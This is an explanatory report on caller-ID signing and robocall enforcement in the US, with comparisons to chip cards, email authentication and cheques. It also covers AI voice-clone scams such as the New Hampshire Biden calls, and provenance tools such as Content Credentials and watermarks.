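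*Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* estimates that 78% of calls between US carriers cross at least one stretch that cannot carry a signature. The estimate comes from a computer model of the network, because its real map is not public. It is probably too high, since it implies that at most 22% of calls arrive signed, and TransNexus has measured far more.

Some companies may be deliberately sending robocalls over older networks to hide their part in them. An older network removes the signature, and the company's name with it, but the company can still claim to have signed the call, as the law requires. TransNexus suspects that this happens, and ACA International, a trade body for debt collectors, told the FCC that scammers do it to avoid being blocked.

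Neither gave a count of such calls. Carriers also commonly pick the cheapest route, and if that route uses old equipment, the signature is lost without anyone intending it. The two cases look the same to the company that receives the call.

### A-level attestations on robocalls

Each month TransNexus lists the ten phone companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they sign. In the last months of 2025 for which TransNexus gives a figure, between 88% and 91% of all the calls signed by the listed companies carried an A. The share was 98.6% in July 2026 and fell to 71% in August, when 27% carried a C. The companies on the list can change from month to month, so the drop may reflect different companies rather than better behaviour.

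Robocallers who rent their numbers can properly receive an A, so calls from spoofed or invalid numbers are better evidence of misuse. The American Bankers Association and other groups examined 12,900 calls that illegally showed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half carried an A or a B. Every A was wrong, but the Bs may have been correct, because a company that gives a B does not vouch for the number.

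TNS found an A on 17% of confirmed spoofed calls in the first half of 2026. It also tracks calls from invalid numbers, such as unassigned ones, where an A is always a mistake or a lie. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57%. The problem therefore extends beyond a few criminal companies, though it is much worse outside the largest carriers.

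The FCC blames loose standards as well as dishonesty. The industry standard lets each phone company decide what proof it needs that a customer may use a number. In 2024, Lingo Telecom accepted its customer's word when it gave A-level attestations to 3,978 spoofed calls that imitated President Biden's voice.

Phone companies also have a financial incentive to avoid careful checks. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, pointed out to the FCC that phone companies earn more when they carry more calls, whether or not the calls are legitimate. A company that turns away a robocaller loses a customer, and most of the benefit goes to people who use other phone companies.

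### Robocall rates by attestation level

Despite this misuse, the attestation level still helps predict which calls are robocalls. In August 2026, TransNexus classed as robocalls 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C.

Applying these rates to 1,000 arriving calls shows how far a phone company could rely on them:

| Attestation | Calls | Robocalls | Other calls |
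|---|---|---|---|
| A | 338 | 5 | 333 |
| B | 57 | 2 | 55 |
| C | 80 | 6 | 74 |

Blocking every call with a C would block about six robocalls and 74 other calls, many of which people would presumably want. The level is more useful alongside other evidence. Phone companies already feed it into software that also uses how many calls a number makes and whether people have complained about it.

This software can also use the signature as a clue, because it identifies the company that signed the call. TransNexus recommends recording how many robocalls each signer sends. The software can then count an A against a call if the company's signed calls are mostly robocalls, even though an A from another company counts in a call's favour.

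Treating a C as a warning can hurt innocent callers. Convo runs a video relay service, in which an interpreter places phone calls for deaf people. It told the FCC that its phone company planned to give its users' calls a C, and that Convo had no affordable way to change this. Convo feared that other companies would then block the calls or label them as spam.

### Why robocall volume is a poor test

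*Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* cites an FCC figure of more than four billion US robocalls a month. The estimate of 58 billion unwanted calls in 2019 is about 4.8 billion a month. The two counts may not cover the same calls, but they don't show a large fall since signing began.

The monthly robocall total is a poor measure of spoofing, however. A robocall is any call that plays a recorded message or that a machine dials, so the total can include pharmacy reminders and school closure notices. It also includes scam calls from numbers the scammer has rented. If every robocaller stopped spoofing and rented numbers instead, call signing would have achieved its aim, but the total would not change.

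The total can also miss the most harmful spoofing. A criminal who shows a bank's number and speaks live to one victim makes a single call, which may not count as a robocall. A better measure would be the share of calls that show a number the caller has no right to use. The bankers' study looked for such calls, but it covered only 47 organisations and did not show whether the problem was growing.

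### Tracing calls

The strongest argument for call signing is that it makes illegal calls easier to trace. Phone companies have 24 hours to answer a tracing request, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). If investigators have to ask five companies in turn and each takes the full day, finding the source takes five days. With a signature, they can go straight to the company that signed the call.

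STI-GA argues that this makes tracing faster and more accurate, but gives no figures for the time saved. The benefit should have grown once companies had to stop borrowing certificates, because a borrowed certificate could lead investigators to the wrong company. GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* dates that rule to 18 September 2025.

ZipDX, which analyses suspicious calls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had examined, and 45 accounted for 90%. Cutting off a few dozen carriers could therefore stop most of these calls, at least until the people behind them set up new companies.

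Finding the source of scam calls does not help if other carriers keep accepting its calls. The National Consumer Law Center gave the example of SK Teleco, which repeated traces had identified as a source of scam robocalls. The carriers that passed on SK Teleco's calls learned this through the traces but kept passing them on.

The FCC can make carriers stop accepting a company's calls by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database, because US phone companies may accept calls only from companies listed there. In November 2026 it removed eight companies that had ignored several requests to trace calls. Other carriers had two days from 13 November to stop accepting those companies' calls. The FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, according to *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026).

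That number probably overstates how many robocallers lost their access. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 registrations. STI-GA found that only 52 of them might belong to companies in the signing system, and only a few of those companies lost their signing permits. Some companies had a second registration under another name, and others quickly filed a new one that met the rules.

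### The repairs under way

In May 2026, the FCC proposed making each phone company check the companies that send it calls. The current rule requires reasonable steps against a high volume of illegal traffic, while the new one would require effective measures against all illegal calls.

Suppose Fern, the phone company from the earlier example, wants to send its calls through a larger carrier. The carrier would have to collect Fern's real street address, not a post office box or virtual office. It would also need the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of Fern, copies of its managers' identity documents, and details of any investigation in the past five years. The carrier would have to verify this information and then monitor Fern's calls. These checks would make it harder for the owners of a company that has been caught to close it and reopen under another name. The checks would start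 at least a year after the FCC published a final rule.

The FCC also wants to limit when a company may give an A. Fern could do so only if it had itself assigned the number to the caller, or if its customer presented a certificate from the company that had. It could no longer rely on the customer's word.

Resellers are a harder case. The FCC proposes that the reseller, which knows the caller best, choose the attestation level and that Fern sign the call at that level. But a dishonest reseller could choose an A for every call, and Fern would have to sign attestations it could not check. The FCC asks whether Fern should keep the final say.

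STI-GA would have to vet companies more thoroughly before giving them signing permits and report its enforcement to the FCC every quarter. The FCC thinks STI-GA may have been too forgiving, since it has never on its own initiative permanently revoked a permit over improper attestation. STI-GA told the FCC that it had contacted some companies after complaints about their attestations, and that they had fixed the problem.

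Other proposals deal with missing signatures. One would bar companies from deliberately sending a call over an old line when they could use an internet route. Together with the proposed blocking of unsigned internet calls, this ban might encourage a dishonest company to disconnect its internet links so that the old line became its only route. The FCC recognises this risk and asks how to prevent it.

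Carriers in the middle of a route would also have to add a C signature to any unsigned call that comes off an old line before passing it on over the internet. A larger share of calls would then arrive signed, but these signatures would not recover the original attestation or the name of the company where the call began. If the FCC adopts the rule, the share of calls that arrive with an A will be a better measure of progress than the share that arrive with any signature.

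In April 2025, the FCC separately proposed requiring the owners of the old lines to adopt some way of authenticating calls. The proposal was still pending in May 2026. The FCC reviews most exemptions from call signing every year, but not the one for old lines, because Congress wrote it into the TRACED Act. ATIS warned the FCC against treating a published standard for old lines as proof that the method was ready to become compulsory.

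The FCC has also tried to make caller ID more useful to the person answering. Its *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025) proposes that when phone companies indicate that a call has an A-level attestation, they also send the caller's verified name or other identity information to the customer's phone. TNS replied that the FCC should first deal with the misuse of A-level attestations. Otherwise, a scammer with a false A could also get a convincing name on the screen.

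The FCC also tightened access to telephone numbers. In December 2025 it required internet phone companies that get numbers directly from the national administrators to certify that they follow its robocall rules (FCC, 2025). *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from getting US numbers directly, aiming to prevent scam robocalls and Chinese espionage. Restricting the supply of numbers could reduce robocalls from rented numbers, which call signing was not designed to stop.

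### Calls from abroad

The United States is more lenient than Britain or France towards foreign calls that show domestic numbers. An American gateway carrier that receives an unsigned call has to sign it, usually with a C, and may then pass it on instead of blocking it. The FCC's proposal to block unsigned calls would exempt gateway carriers, because companies in many other countries do not sign calls.

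Border blocking prevents the simplest form of foreign spoofing even without cooperation from abroad, but it would probably stop fewer scams in the United States than this suggests. A consultant to the American Bankers Association found that most illegal calls start inside the country, because scammers set up US phone companies to place them. Once the victim answers, the company connects the call over the internet to a call centre abroad. A British-style block would not catch these calls because they never cross the border with a false number.

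The United States also lets foreign phone companies join its signing system. STI-GA decided in 2025 that a company can be based anywhere as long as it uses its certificate only to sign calls from US numbers. This lets an honest foreign company sign its own calls instead of relying on a gateway carrier's C attestation. But US regulators may find it harder to punish a foreign company for false attestations, and the FCC has asked whether it would have enough legal power to do so.

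### Sending the signature separately

In July 2021 ATIS and the IETF approved a standard for out-of-band signing, which sends the token over the internet while the call travels on an old line. The database that receives the token copies it to every other such database in the country, and the recipient's phone company looks it up using the caller's and recipient's numbers.

The databases store the tokens unencrypted, so someone who breaks into one could learn who is calling whom across the country. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* proposes Sidecar, an alternative that hides this information even from the companies running the servers.

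In Sidecar, the sending company uses the two phone numbers and the time of the call to calculate a secret, with help from several servers that cannot see these details. It encrypts the token with this secret, which also determines where the token is stored. The receiving company knows the same details, so it can calculate the same secret, find the token and decrypt it. The servers change their keys regularly. As long as one of them deletes its old keys, nobody can decrypt old records.

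The researchers tested Sidecar and their own version of the existing standard on ten small cloud computers. Sidecar added a median of about 0.4 seconds to call setup, which most callers would not notice. With 2,000 simulated phone companies sending requests, it delivered 54.31% of tokens within three seconds, compared with 3.74% for the existing standard. Nearly half of Sidecar's tokens still missed that limit, so a national system would need far more computing power. Sidecar would also deliver a false A as reliably as a true one.

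### Checking the caller through the sound of the call

Another approach avoids the phone companies. In 2023, Wang and colleagues built prototypes to check a caller's number, which worked across landline, mobile and internet networks. *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) hides the proof in the sound of the caller's voice, which every kind of phone line can carry.

CallShield needs a secret that both sides already share. Park Bank could give one to a customer when she opens her account. When the bank rings her, her phone sends a challenge, and the bank's phone uses the secret to calculate the correct reply. Both phones send their messages by making tiny changes to the speech, which carry only 25 bits a second, or about three letters of text.

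Phone lines distort sound, so some bits arrive wrong. On clear speech, the software read 98% of individual bits correctly, but only 67% of complete messages arrived without a mistake. CallShield therefore adds error correction and resends messages that fail. With both, it authenticated 99.2% of genuine callers on clear audio and more than 95% with common kinds of distortion. It never accepted an attacker who lacked the secret.

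The check takes 63 seconds on average, long enough for a scammer to persuade someone to read out a passcode, so the customer would have to say nothing important until it finished. On a poor line, up to one in 20 genuine calls would fail the check. The customer could not treat every failure as fraud, but she could hang up and ring the bank herself.

CallShield cannot help with a first call from a hospital or a delivery driver, because the caller and the person answering have no shared secret. But one bank could introduce it for its own customers without waiting for thousands of phone companies to replace their equipment.

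## The four repairs compared

Payment cards appear twice in the table below because Britain and the United States replaced the magnetic stripe about ten years apart. A dash means that nobody has published enough to fill the cell.

| | US cheques | British cards | US cards | Email | US caller ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis recognised | 2021–22 | 2002 | About 2010 | Early 2000s | 2010 |
| Usable standard | No common one | Mid-1990s | Mid-1990s | 2012 | 2018 |
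| First binding rule | None | January 2005 | October 2015 | February 2024 | June 2021 |
| Most traffic protected | – | About 2005 | Between 2016 and 2022 | – | July 2026 |
| Years from standard to most traffic | – | About 10 | More than 20 | – | About 8 |
| Who paid for equipment | Firms that buy positive pay | Banks and shops | Banks and shops | Senders | Phone companies |
| Who bears fraud losses | Banks and careless customers | In shops: banks, or shops without chip terminals | In shops: banks, or shops without chip terminals | The people and firms deceived | The people deceived |
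| Who coordinated | Nobody | Banks and retailers jointly | Card networks | IETF, then mailbox providers | FCC and an industry body |
| Change in fraud | Reports rose from 350,000 in 2021 to 680,000 in 2022 | Fell from 14.1 basis points in 2004 to 5.7 in 2025 | Counterfeits on signature-network debit: 9.0 basis points in 2015, 8.0 in 2023 | – | – |

The cheque column describes positive pay and leaves out magnetic-ink numbering because the numbering does not show who wrote a cheque. The published email scans count domains, not the share of messages that arrive with authentication.

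The date for British cards is an estimate. Financial Cryptography, citing the BBC, reported that about 600,000 of 860,000 British tills (70%) had the new equipment when liability shifted in January 2005. If banks had met their target of putting chip and PIN on 80% of cards, about 56% of payments in shops could have used it. The date for caller ID is based on all signatures, including unusable ones.

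### Who pays when the system fails

Economists who study security argue that people run a system more carefully if they pay for its failures. Their best-known evidence comes from cash machines. In *Judd v. Citibank*, a New York customer denied making withdrawals that the bank's experts said she must have made. The court asked whether to believe "the person or the machine", and believed her. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reports that by the early 1990s, Federal Reserve rules made American banks refund every disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was cheating. Customers who lied cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year.

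British banks told customers that cash machines did not make mistakes, so the customer must be wrong, lying or the victim of a relative. This made theft by the banks' own staff harder to catch. Employees who stole a card and PIN mostly used them near the victim's home, and the banks treated withdrawals near home as a sign that the customer had been careless. Branches also turned complaints away, so head offices had no record of them and could not spot a pattern.

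Anderson was advising hundreds of customers who were suing the banks, so he was not a neutral observer. But the official estimate of the error rate moved towards his own guess of one in 10,000 transactions. In June 1992 a minister put the rate at no more than two in three million, and during the lawsuit the estimate rose to one in 34,000. At Anderson's rate, someone who used a cash machine every week for 50 years, or 2,600 times, would have about a one in four chance of meeting an error.

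*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) says that British banks spent more on security than American ones and still suffered more fraud. It blames moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. However, it gives no figures, and American banks were not especially careful buyers of security equipment. At least 1,000 of them processed their own card payments, but Anderson learned from salesmen that only 300 processing centres had installed the secure devices that hide PINs from a bank's own programmers. The burden of proof clearly changed how banks treated complaints, but its effect on what they bought is less clear.

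New technology can also shift the burden of fraud to customers. British banks had to prove that a customer's handwritten instructions were genuine, but Bohm (2000) found in *Electronic Commerce* that some banks were adopting terms for telephone and online banking that could make customers pay for transactions they had not authorised.

Hayashi, Moore and Sullivan (2015), in *The Economics of Retail Payments Security*, use invented numbers to show how a liability shift changes the decision to adopt chips. Suppose chips prevent fraud worth 4 if both the bank and the shop adopt them, and cost each side 2. Before the shift, the bank bears the fraud, so a shop that buys a terminal loses 2 and gains nothing. Shops therefore don't buy terminals, and banks have no reason to issue chip cards. After the shift, the results compared with doing nothing are:

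| Shop's result, bank's result | Bank keeps the stripe | Bank issues chip cards |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop keeps the stripe** | 0, 0 | −4, +2 |
| **Shop buys a chip terminal** | −2, 0 | −2, +2 |

The bank now does better with chips whatever the shop does. Once it issues them, the shop would rather lose 2 than 4, so both adopt. (The article prints −2 for the bank in the top right-hand cell, which leaves out the 4 in losses that the bank has passed to the shop. With that number, both sides could also stay with the stripe indefinitely.)

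The shop adopts only to avoid a larger loss. If it expected to lose 1 to fraud instead of 4, it would keep its old terminal. American merchants behaved roughly like this in the first year after the shift. Hayashi and colleagues found that grocery stores, which lost 12.6 basis points on stripe payments, already took 46% of in-person sales by chip, while travel companies, which lost 9.0, took 18%.

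The liability explanation fits Britain fairly well, since most tills were ready by the day liability for fraud losses shifted. But British banks and retailers were also running a joint programme, so the shift does not fully explain the result. American card networks used the same kind of liability shift, yet chips took about a decade from the first announcement in 2011 to reach nearly 90% of in-person payments. Certification queues and the debit routing rule delayed even shops that wanted to avoid liability.

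American banks also had little more to lose from fraud per dollar of debit card spending in 2023 than in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* puts all fraud losses on larger issuers' debit cards, including online fraud, at 7.8 basis points of spending in 2011 and 17.6 in 2023. Banks bore 59.8% of those losses in 2011 and 28.3% in 2023, so their own losses were 7.8 × 0.598 = 4.7 basis points in 2011 and 17.6 × 0.283 = 5.0 in 2023. Merchants' losses, calculated the same way, rose from 3.0 to 8.8 basis points.

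Varian (2000) argued in *Managing Online Security Risks* that liability should go to whoever can best manage the risk. The American rule only partly met that test. Shops could buy terminals, and those that didn't bore the losses. But only banks and networks could retire the magnetic stripe or require a PIN, and the banks' losses per dollar had hardly changed.

The liability explanation fits cheques less well. American law has long settled which bank pays for a forgery, yet most banks stopped comparing signatures because paying for forgeries was cheaper. A bank that bears a loss will reduce it only while prevention costs less than the fraud. Clear liability can therefore leave a channel open to forgery. That may be sensible, and Cooper and Zywicki argue that a payment system should not aim for zero fraud.

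Phone companies bear little of what victims of caller ID spoofing lose. Anderson and Moore repeat Varian's example of a computer owner who might pay $20 to stop a virus from wrecking his own disk, but not to stop it from attacking someone else's website. A phone company that vets its customers carefully is in a similar position, because most of the people it protects use other companies. This helps explain why so many companies signed calls, as the law required, but gave A-level attestations to numbers they had not checked. Even so, the law got about half of calls signed without making phone companies pay for fraud.

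### Companies that can set terms for everyone

Four card networks could set one date for nearly all American shops, and three mailbox providers could do much the same for bulk senders. Large firms respond quickly to such power. In 2006 the card networks set up a joint council to maintain a standard for protecting stored card data, and required the largest merchants to have an outside assessor check them every year. Hayashi, Moore and Sullivan report that the share of Visa's largest merchants with proof of compliance rose from 12% in early 2006 to 91% at the end of 2008, and from 15% to 87% in the next tier. Small online merchants had reached only 61% by 2014, and about five million of the smallest merchants could assess themselves.

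Nearly all of the largest merchants had given the card networks certificates of compliance, but these did not guarantee that the data was safe. Thieves still took the details of 40 million cards from Target in 2013 and 56 million from Home Depot in 2014. Similarly, many bulk senders met Google's and Yahoo's requirement for a DMARC record by publishing one that requested no action against mail that failed the check.

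A dominant company's power may also extend only to the businesses it has contracts with. Visa and MasterCard required online shops to use HTTPS, which encrypts a web connection and lets the browser check the site's certificate. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 such certificates, compared with 40 million .com domains alone. Most other sites took no card payments, so they had no such contract. Google later tried to remove the obstacles to HTTPS for the rest of the web. *Inside "MOAR TLS"* (Emily Schechter, 2017) describes that project. By then, HTTPS was more than 20 years old and had only recently begun to spread, slowly.

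The US telephone industry also has a few very large companies, but their size has not been enough to ensure that call signatures reach the recipient's carrier. TNS found that only 17% of calls from the seven largest carriers to smaller ones arrived with a signature in 2023. Gmail can refuse a message when it arrives, but a large carrier can sign a call correctly and still have the signature lost on another company's old equipment.

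Anderson and Moore describe a model by Varian that helps explain the difference. They compare security to a city wall on which each family guards one stretch. In a siege, the city is only as safe as its laziest family, so adding families makes it less safe. Call signing has the same weakness, because every company on a call's route must pass the signature on. If each had a 90% chance of doing so, 73% of signatures would survive a route with three companies (0.9³), and 53% would survive a route with six.

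A thief with a copied card stripe likewise needs only one shop that still swipes cards. Email depends less on the weakest participant. If Park Bank publishes a "reject" policy, Gmail can block forgeries of the bank's address even if no other bank has one. This is one reason to expect a few large mailbox providers to achieve more than a few large phone companies.

### Gains for the first user

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a security protocol adopted when nobody wants to go first. A government or dominant company can require all users, or only some, to adopt it. Designers can bundle it with something people already want, or make it useful inside a single organisation. Groups can agree to adopt it together, and someone can subsidise the cost. The older repairs used most of these methods. Congress required call signing, the US government required its own agencies to use DMARC, British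 banks and shops agreed on a joint timetable, and Britain's NCSC gave public bodies free help with DMARC.

The easiest way to get a repair adopted is to offer a benefit that does not depend on anyone else adopting it. SSH, a secure way to give commands to a distant computer, spread easily because most people used it within their own organisation, so a company that switched its own machines got almost the full benefit at once. Magnetic-ink numbering had the same advantage, because a bank's cheques come back to it for sorting. Magnetic-ink numbering is also the only change in this history that clearly reached most traffic before anyone faced a penalty, although many British tills had chip and PIN by the day of the liability shift.

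When organisations adopt a protocol for their own benefit, it may spread only as far as that benefit extends. IPsec can encrypt and authenticate any internet traffic, but Ozment and Schechter found that organisations mainly used it to connect their own staff, which did little to encourage adoption elsewhere. Call signing began similarly, working well within Comcast's network before it worked between companies.

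DMARC also greatly benefited some early users, such as PayPal. A small firm that criminals rarely imitate gains much less from a strict policy, and most such firms still don't have one.

A company that goes first can even lose business. 3-D Secure requires an online shopper to enter a password or a code from her bank, and some shoppers give up. In another invented example from Hayashi, Moore and Sullivan, a shop that adopts it saves 2 in fraud but loses 3 in sales to a rival that has not. Each shop does better without it, whatever its rival does, although each would gain 2 if both adopted it. If the saving rises to 4, each does better by adopting it.

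Shops save more by using the check if banks take over their fraud losses. Many French banks did this in 2008, and the Bank of France worked with banks and shops to reduce abandoned purchases. By 2013, 43% of French online merchants used 3-D Secure, for nearly 30% of online sales by value. In the United States, survey estimates of adoption that year ranged from 3% to 21% of merchants.

The French case also shows how the three explanations fit together. In Ozment and Schechter's model, each raises the benefit of adopting. A liability shift lets adopters avoid losses, a dominant company gives them access to its customers, and magnetic ink saved them labour. A repair can combine these benefits. The American chip rollout had both a liability shift and concentration but was still slow, so the size of the benefit to each shop and the practical obstacles also matter.

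### Limits of the comparison

Four channels are too few to separate these causes, and the two card columns share a technology and some companies. The table also leaves out methods that never spread, such as Sender ID for email and SIP Identity for calls. It may therefore be better evidence of how long a successful repair takes than of what makes one succeed.

The cases also influenced one another. Britain's switch to chip cards pushed counterfeiters towards countries that still used the magnetic stripe, including the United States. When the United States later adopted chips, this helped to reduce losses on British cards. American card networks copied a liability rule that Europe had already tried, and email engineers helped start the work on call signing. Because of these links, the five columns provide less evidence than five independent experiments would.

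Some of the intervals depend heavily on the choice of dates. The chip standard existed in the mid-1990s, but Visa and MasterCard began licensing the technology that smaller American debit networks needed only in February 2014. Counting from then would cut the American interval from more than 20 years to at most eight, about the same as for caller ID.

France also changed how it calculated online card fraud in 2013, which lowered the reported rate. Hayashi, Moore and Sullivan made a rough correction for the change and concluded that the rate had probably continued to fall. The American debit figures depend on estimates of how much spending took place in shops.

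For caller ID, the regulator has not settled what to measure. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News Regulatory Update* (2025) reports that the FCC was asking whether to judge call signing by its effect on illegally spoofed calls or on all illegal robocalls. Robocall counts can mislead as a measure of call signing. Americans received just under 3.8 billion robocalls in October 2025, nearly 24% fewer than a year earlier, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). Wider signing probably did not cause the drop, because the share of calls arriving signed fell for most of that year, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2025* (2025).

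## Cloned voices and synthetic media

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It urged them to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. Both the caller ID number and the voice were fake, but call signing was designed to detect only the fake number.

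### The New Hampshire calls

Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, at 8:57 on the Saturday morning and had two finished recordings by 10:13, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024). The magician used software from Eleven Labs and charged $150.

Kramer chose the spoofed number with more care. He wanted a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer a local call. In a campaign-finance filing, he found the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was leading an effort to get voters to write Biden's name on the ballot. The caller ID also showed the name of the former chair's spouse, who held the phone account. Phone companies commonly look up the caller's name from the number, so a spoofed number can cause a real person's name to appear.

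Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which placed 9,581 calls using equipment from its sister company, Life Corporation. Life passed calls to the phone company Lingo Telecom, which completed 3,978 of them and gave each an A-level attestation, vouching that the caller had the right to use the number. The rest presumably went through other carriers or did not connect.

In the settlement, the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo said it automatically gave an A when it had itself assigned the customer's number. A customer that also used other carriers' numbers could get an A by certifying that it had checked its clients' right to use them. Life had signed such a certificate and had been a customer for 16 years without unusual traffic, so Lingo checked nothing further. When it proposed a fine, the FCC (2024) argued that the false A made other phone companies less likely to block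 the calls or flag them as suspicious.

Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had proposed, and to tighten its procedures. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

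That November a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters after he failed to appear in their civil case. He told Insurance Journal (2025) that he would not pay, and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine. Lingo had more reason to settle, because a phone company can't carry calls if the FCC cuts it off.

### A false number and a false voice

The number and the voice can each be true or false, which gives four kinds of call:

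| | Speaker's real voice | Cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| **Number the caller may use** | A bank clerk rings from the bank | A scammer imitates a grandson from a rented number |
| **Spoofed number** | A scammer shows the bank's number and speaks live | The New Hampshire calls |

Call signing can help with the bottom row if the phone company checks who may use the number, but not with the scammer in the top right-hand cell. If Kramer had rented a New Hampshire number, Lingo could properly have given calls with the same recording an A.

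The FCC also based its fine on the spoofed number. The Truth in Caller ID Act prohibits deceptive spoofing whatever the caller says, although the FCC noted that a cloned voice can be further evidence of intent to deceive.

In February 2024, 18 days after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that an older law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, covers voices made with AI. The act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Robocalls with AI voices remain legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although many headlines announced that they were now illegal. The law would probably have covered the New Hampshire message without the ruling, because the message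 was a recording.

### What cloned voices cost

Nobody publishes a reliable total for losses to voice cloning. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first with a section on AI. That section covered 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Those losses are about 4% of the $20.877 billion total given in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026).

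Most of the AI losses were probably not due to phone calls. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of them, or 71%, to investment scams, which often use fake profiles and videos of famous people. Moneywise (2026) reports losses of $19 million from confidence and romance scams, apparently those involving AI. The FBI's category for these scams includes calls from a supposed grandchild in trouble, so on these figures such calls account for at most about 2% of the AI losses.

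The true figure could be much higher, because victims can report a clone only if they realise they heard one. SecureWorld treats the $893 million as a minimum. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received more than a million reports of scammers pretending to be someone else, with losses of $3.5 billion, up nearly 20% in a year. But that includes text messages about unpaid road tolls and many other frauds that need no cloned voice. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, cites $15.9 billion for all fraud losses reported to the FTC that year, up from $12.5 billion.

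### Can people or software hear the difference?

People are poor at recognising cloned voices. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners who heard a real voice and its clone thought they were the same person about 80% of the time. When they heard a single AI voice, they recognised it as artificial only about 60% of the time. In another 2025 study, by Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62% of real ones. A listener's opinion that a voice "sounds human" is therefore almost no evidence that it is.

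These listeners knew that some voices were fake and had time to think. Someone whose daughter seems to be crying on a bad line would probably do worse.

Software can do better on recordings from a known generator. After the New Hampshire calls, the security company Pindrop identified Eleven Labs' software as the source. New material is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues collected fakes that circulated online in 2024 and tested existing open-source detectors on them. For audio, the detectors' scores on a standard measure of accuracy were 48% lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better.

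Even a good detector produces many false alarms if clones are rare. If a bank received 100,000 calls a month, 20 of them from clones, and its software caught 90% of clones but also flagged 1% of real customers, it would flag 18 clones and about 1,000 customers. The bank could sensibly ask all the flagged callers an extra security question, but it could not hang up on them.

With a shared secret, nobody has to judge whether the voice is real. CallShield, the system that hides a proof of identity in the sound of a call, tests whether the caller's phone has the right key, so even a perfect imitation of the voice fails. Rabhi and colleagues assume that an attacker can play synthetic speech into the call and fully control his own phone, but cannot steal the key or take over a call in progress. A family can get some of the same protection by agreeing on a password.

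### Content Credentials, from camera to social platform

Engineers are trying to attach proof of origin to image, video and audio files. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A Content Credential is a signed record of how a file was made and edited.

Ines, a hypothetical news photographer, takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera computes a fingerprint of the image, lists details such as the time and the camera model, and signs both with a secret key. A certificate shows that the key belongs to a camera of that make. If someone later changes the image without updating the record, the image no longer matches the fingerprint, just as a message edited by a mailing list no longer matches its DKIM signature.

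Honest editing also changes the image, so the editing program has to make a new record that refers to the old one:

| Stage | The picture | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Ines photographs the street | The camera signs the first record |
| Editing program | She crops and brightens it | The program lists the changes, includes the camera's record and signs again |
| Newspaper's website | The paper publishes the complete file | A reader's software can check both signatures |
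| Social platform | A reader uploads the file, and the platform makes a smaller copy | The platform usually discards the record |
| Screenshot | Another reader's phone makes a new image of the screen | There is no record to copy |

Making a smaller copy saves the platform space, and removing hidden data protects users who don't realise that a photograph contains their location. But even if the platform kept Ines's record, the fingerprint would not match the smaller image. The platform would have to check the record on arrival and sign a new one for its own copy.

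This resembles the loss of call signatures on old telephone equipment, and the C2PA standard offers a remedy similar to out-of-band signing. Ines's editing program can store a copy of the record online and put an invisible mark in the picture that points to it. If the mark survives, software can use it to retrieve the record, even when given only a screenshot.

A valid record does not show that the picture is truthful. Ines could photograph a staged scene, or point her camera at a picture on a screen. A camera can also put a valid signature on an image it did not take. In September 2025 a photographer found that he could make a Nikon camera do this with its multiple-exposure feature. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates, so honest photographers also lost the service.

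### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal in the picture, sound or text itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID adds one when Google's AI produces the output. In an image, it changes pixels imperceptibly, in a pattern that a matching detector has been trained to find. In text, it uses a secret key to favour some words over others that would work about equally well. One word is not enough to detect the watermark, but over a few hundred words the detector can find more favoured words than chance would produce.

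A watermark is spread through the content, so it can survive changes that destroy a Content Credential, such as resizing or moderate compression. But it carries much less information. AudioSeal, a watermark for synthetic speech, holds 16 bits, enough to distinguish 65,536 values but not to list the edits to a recording.

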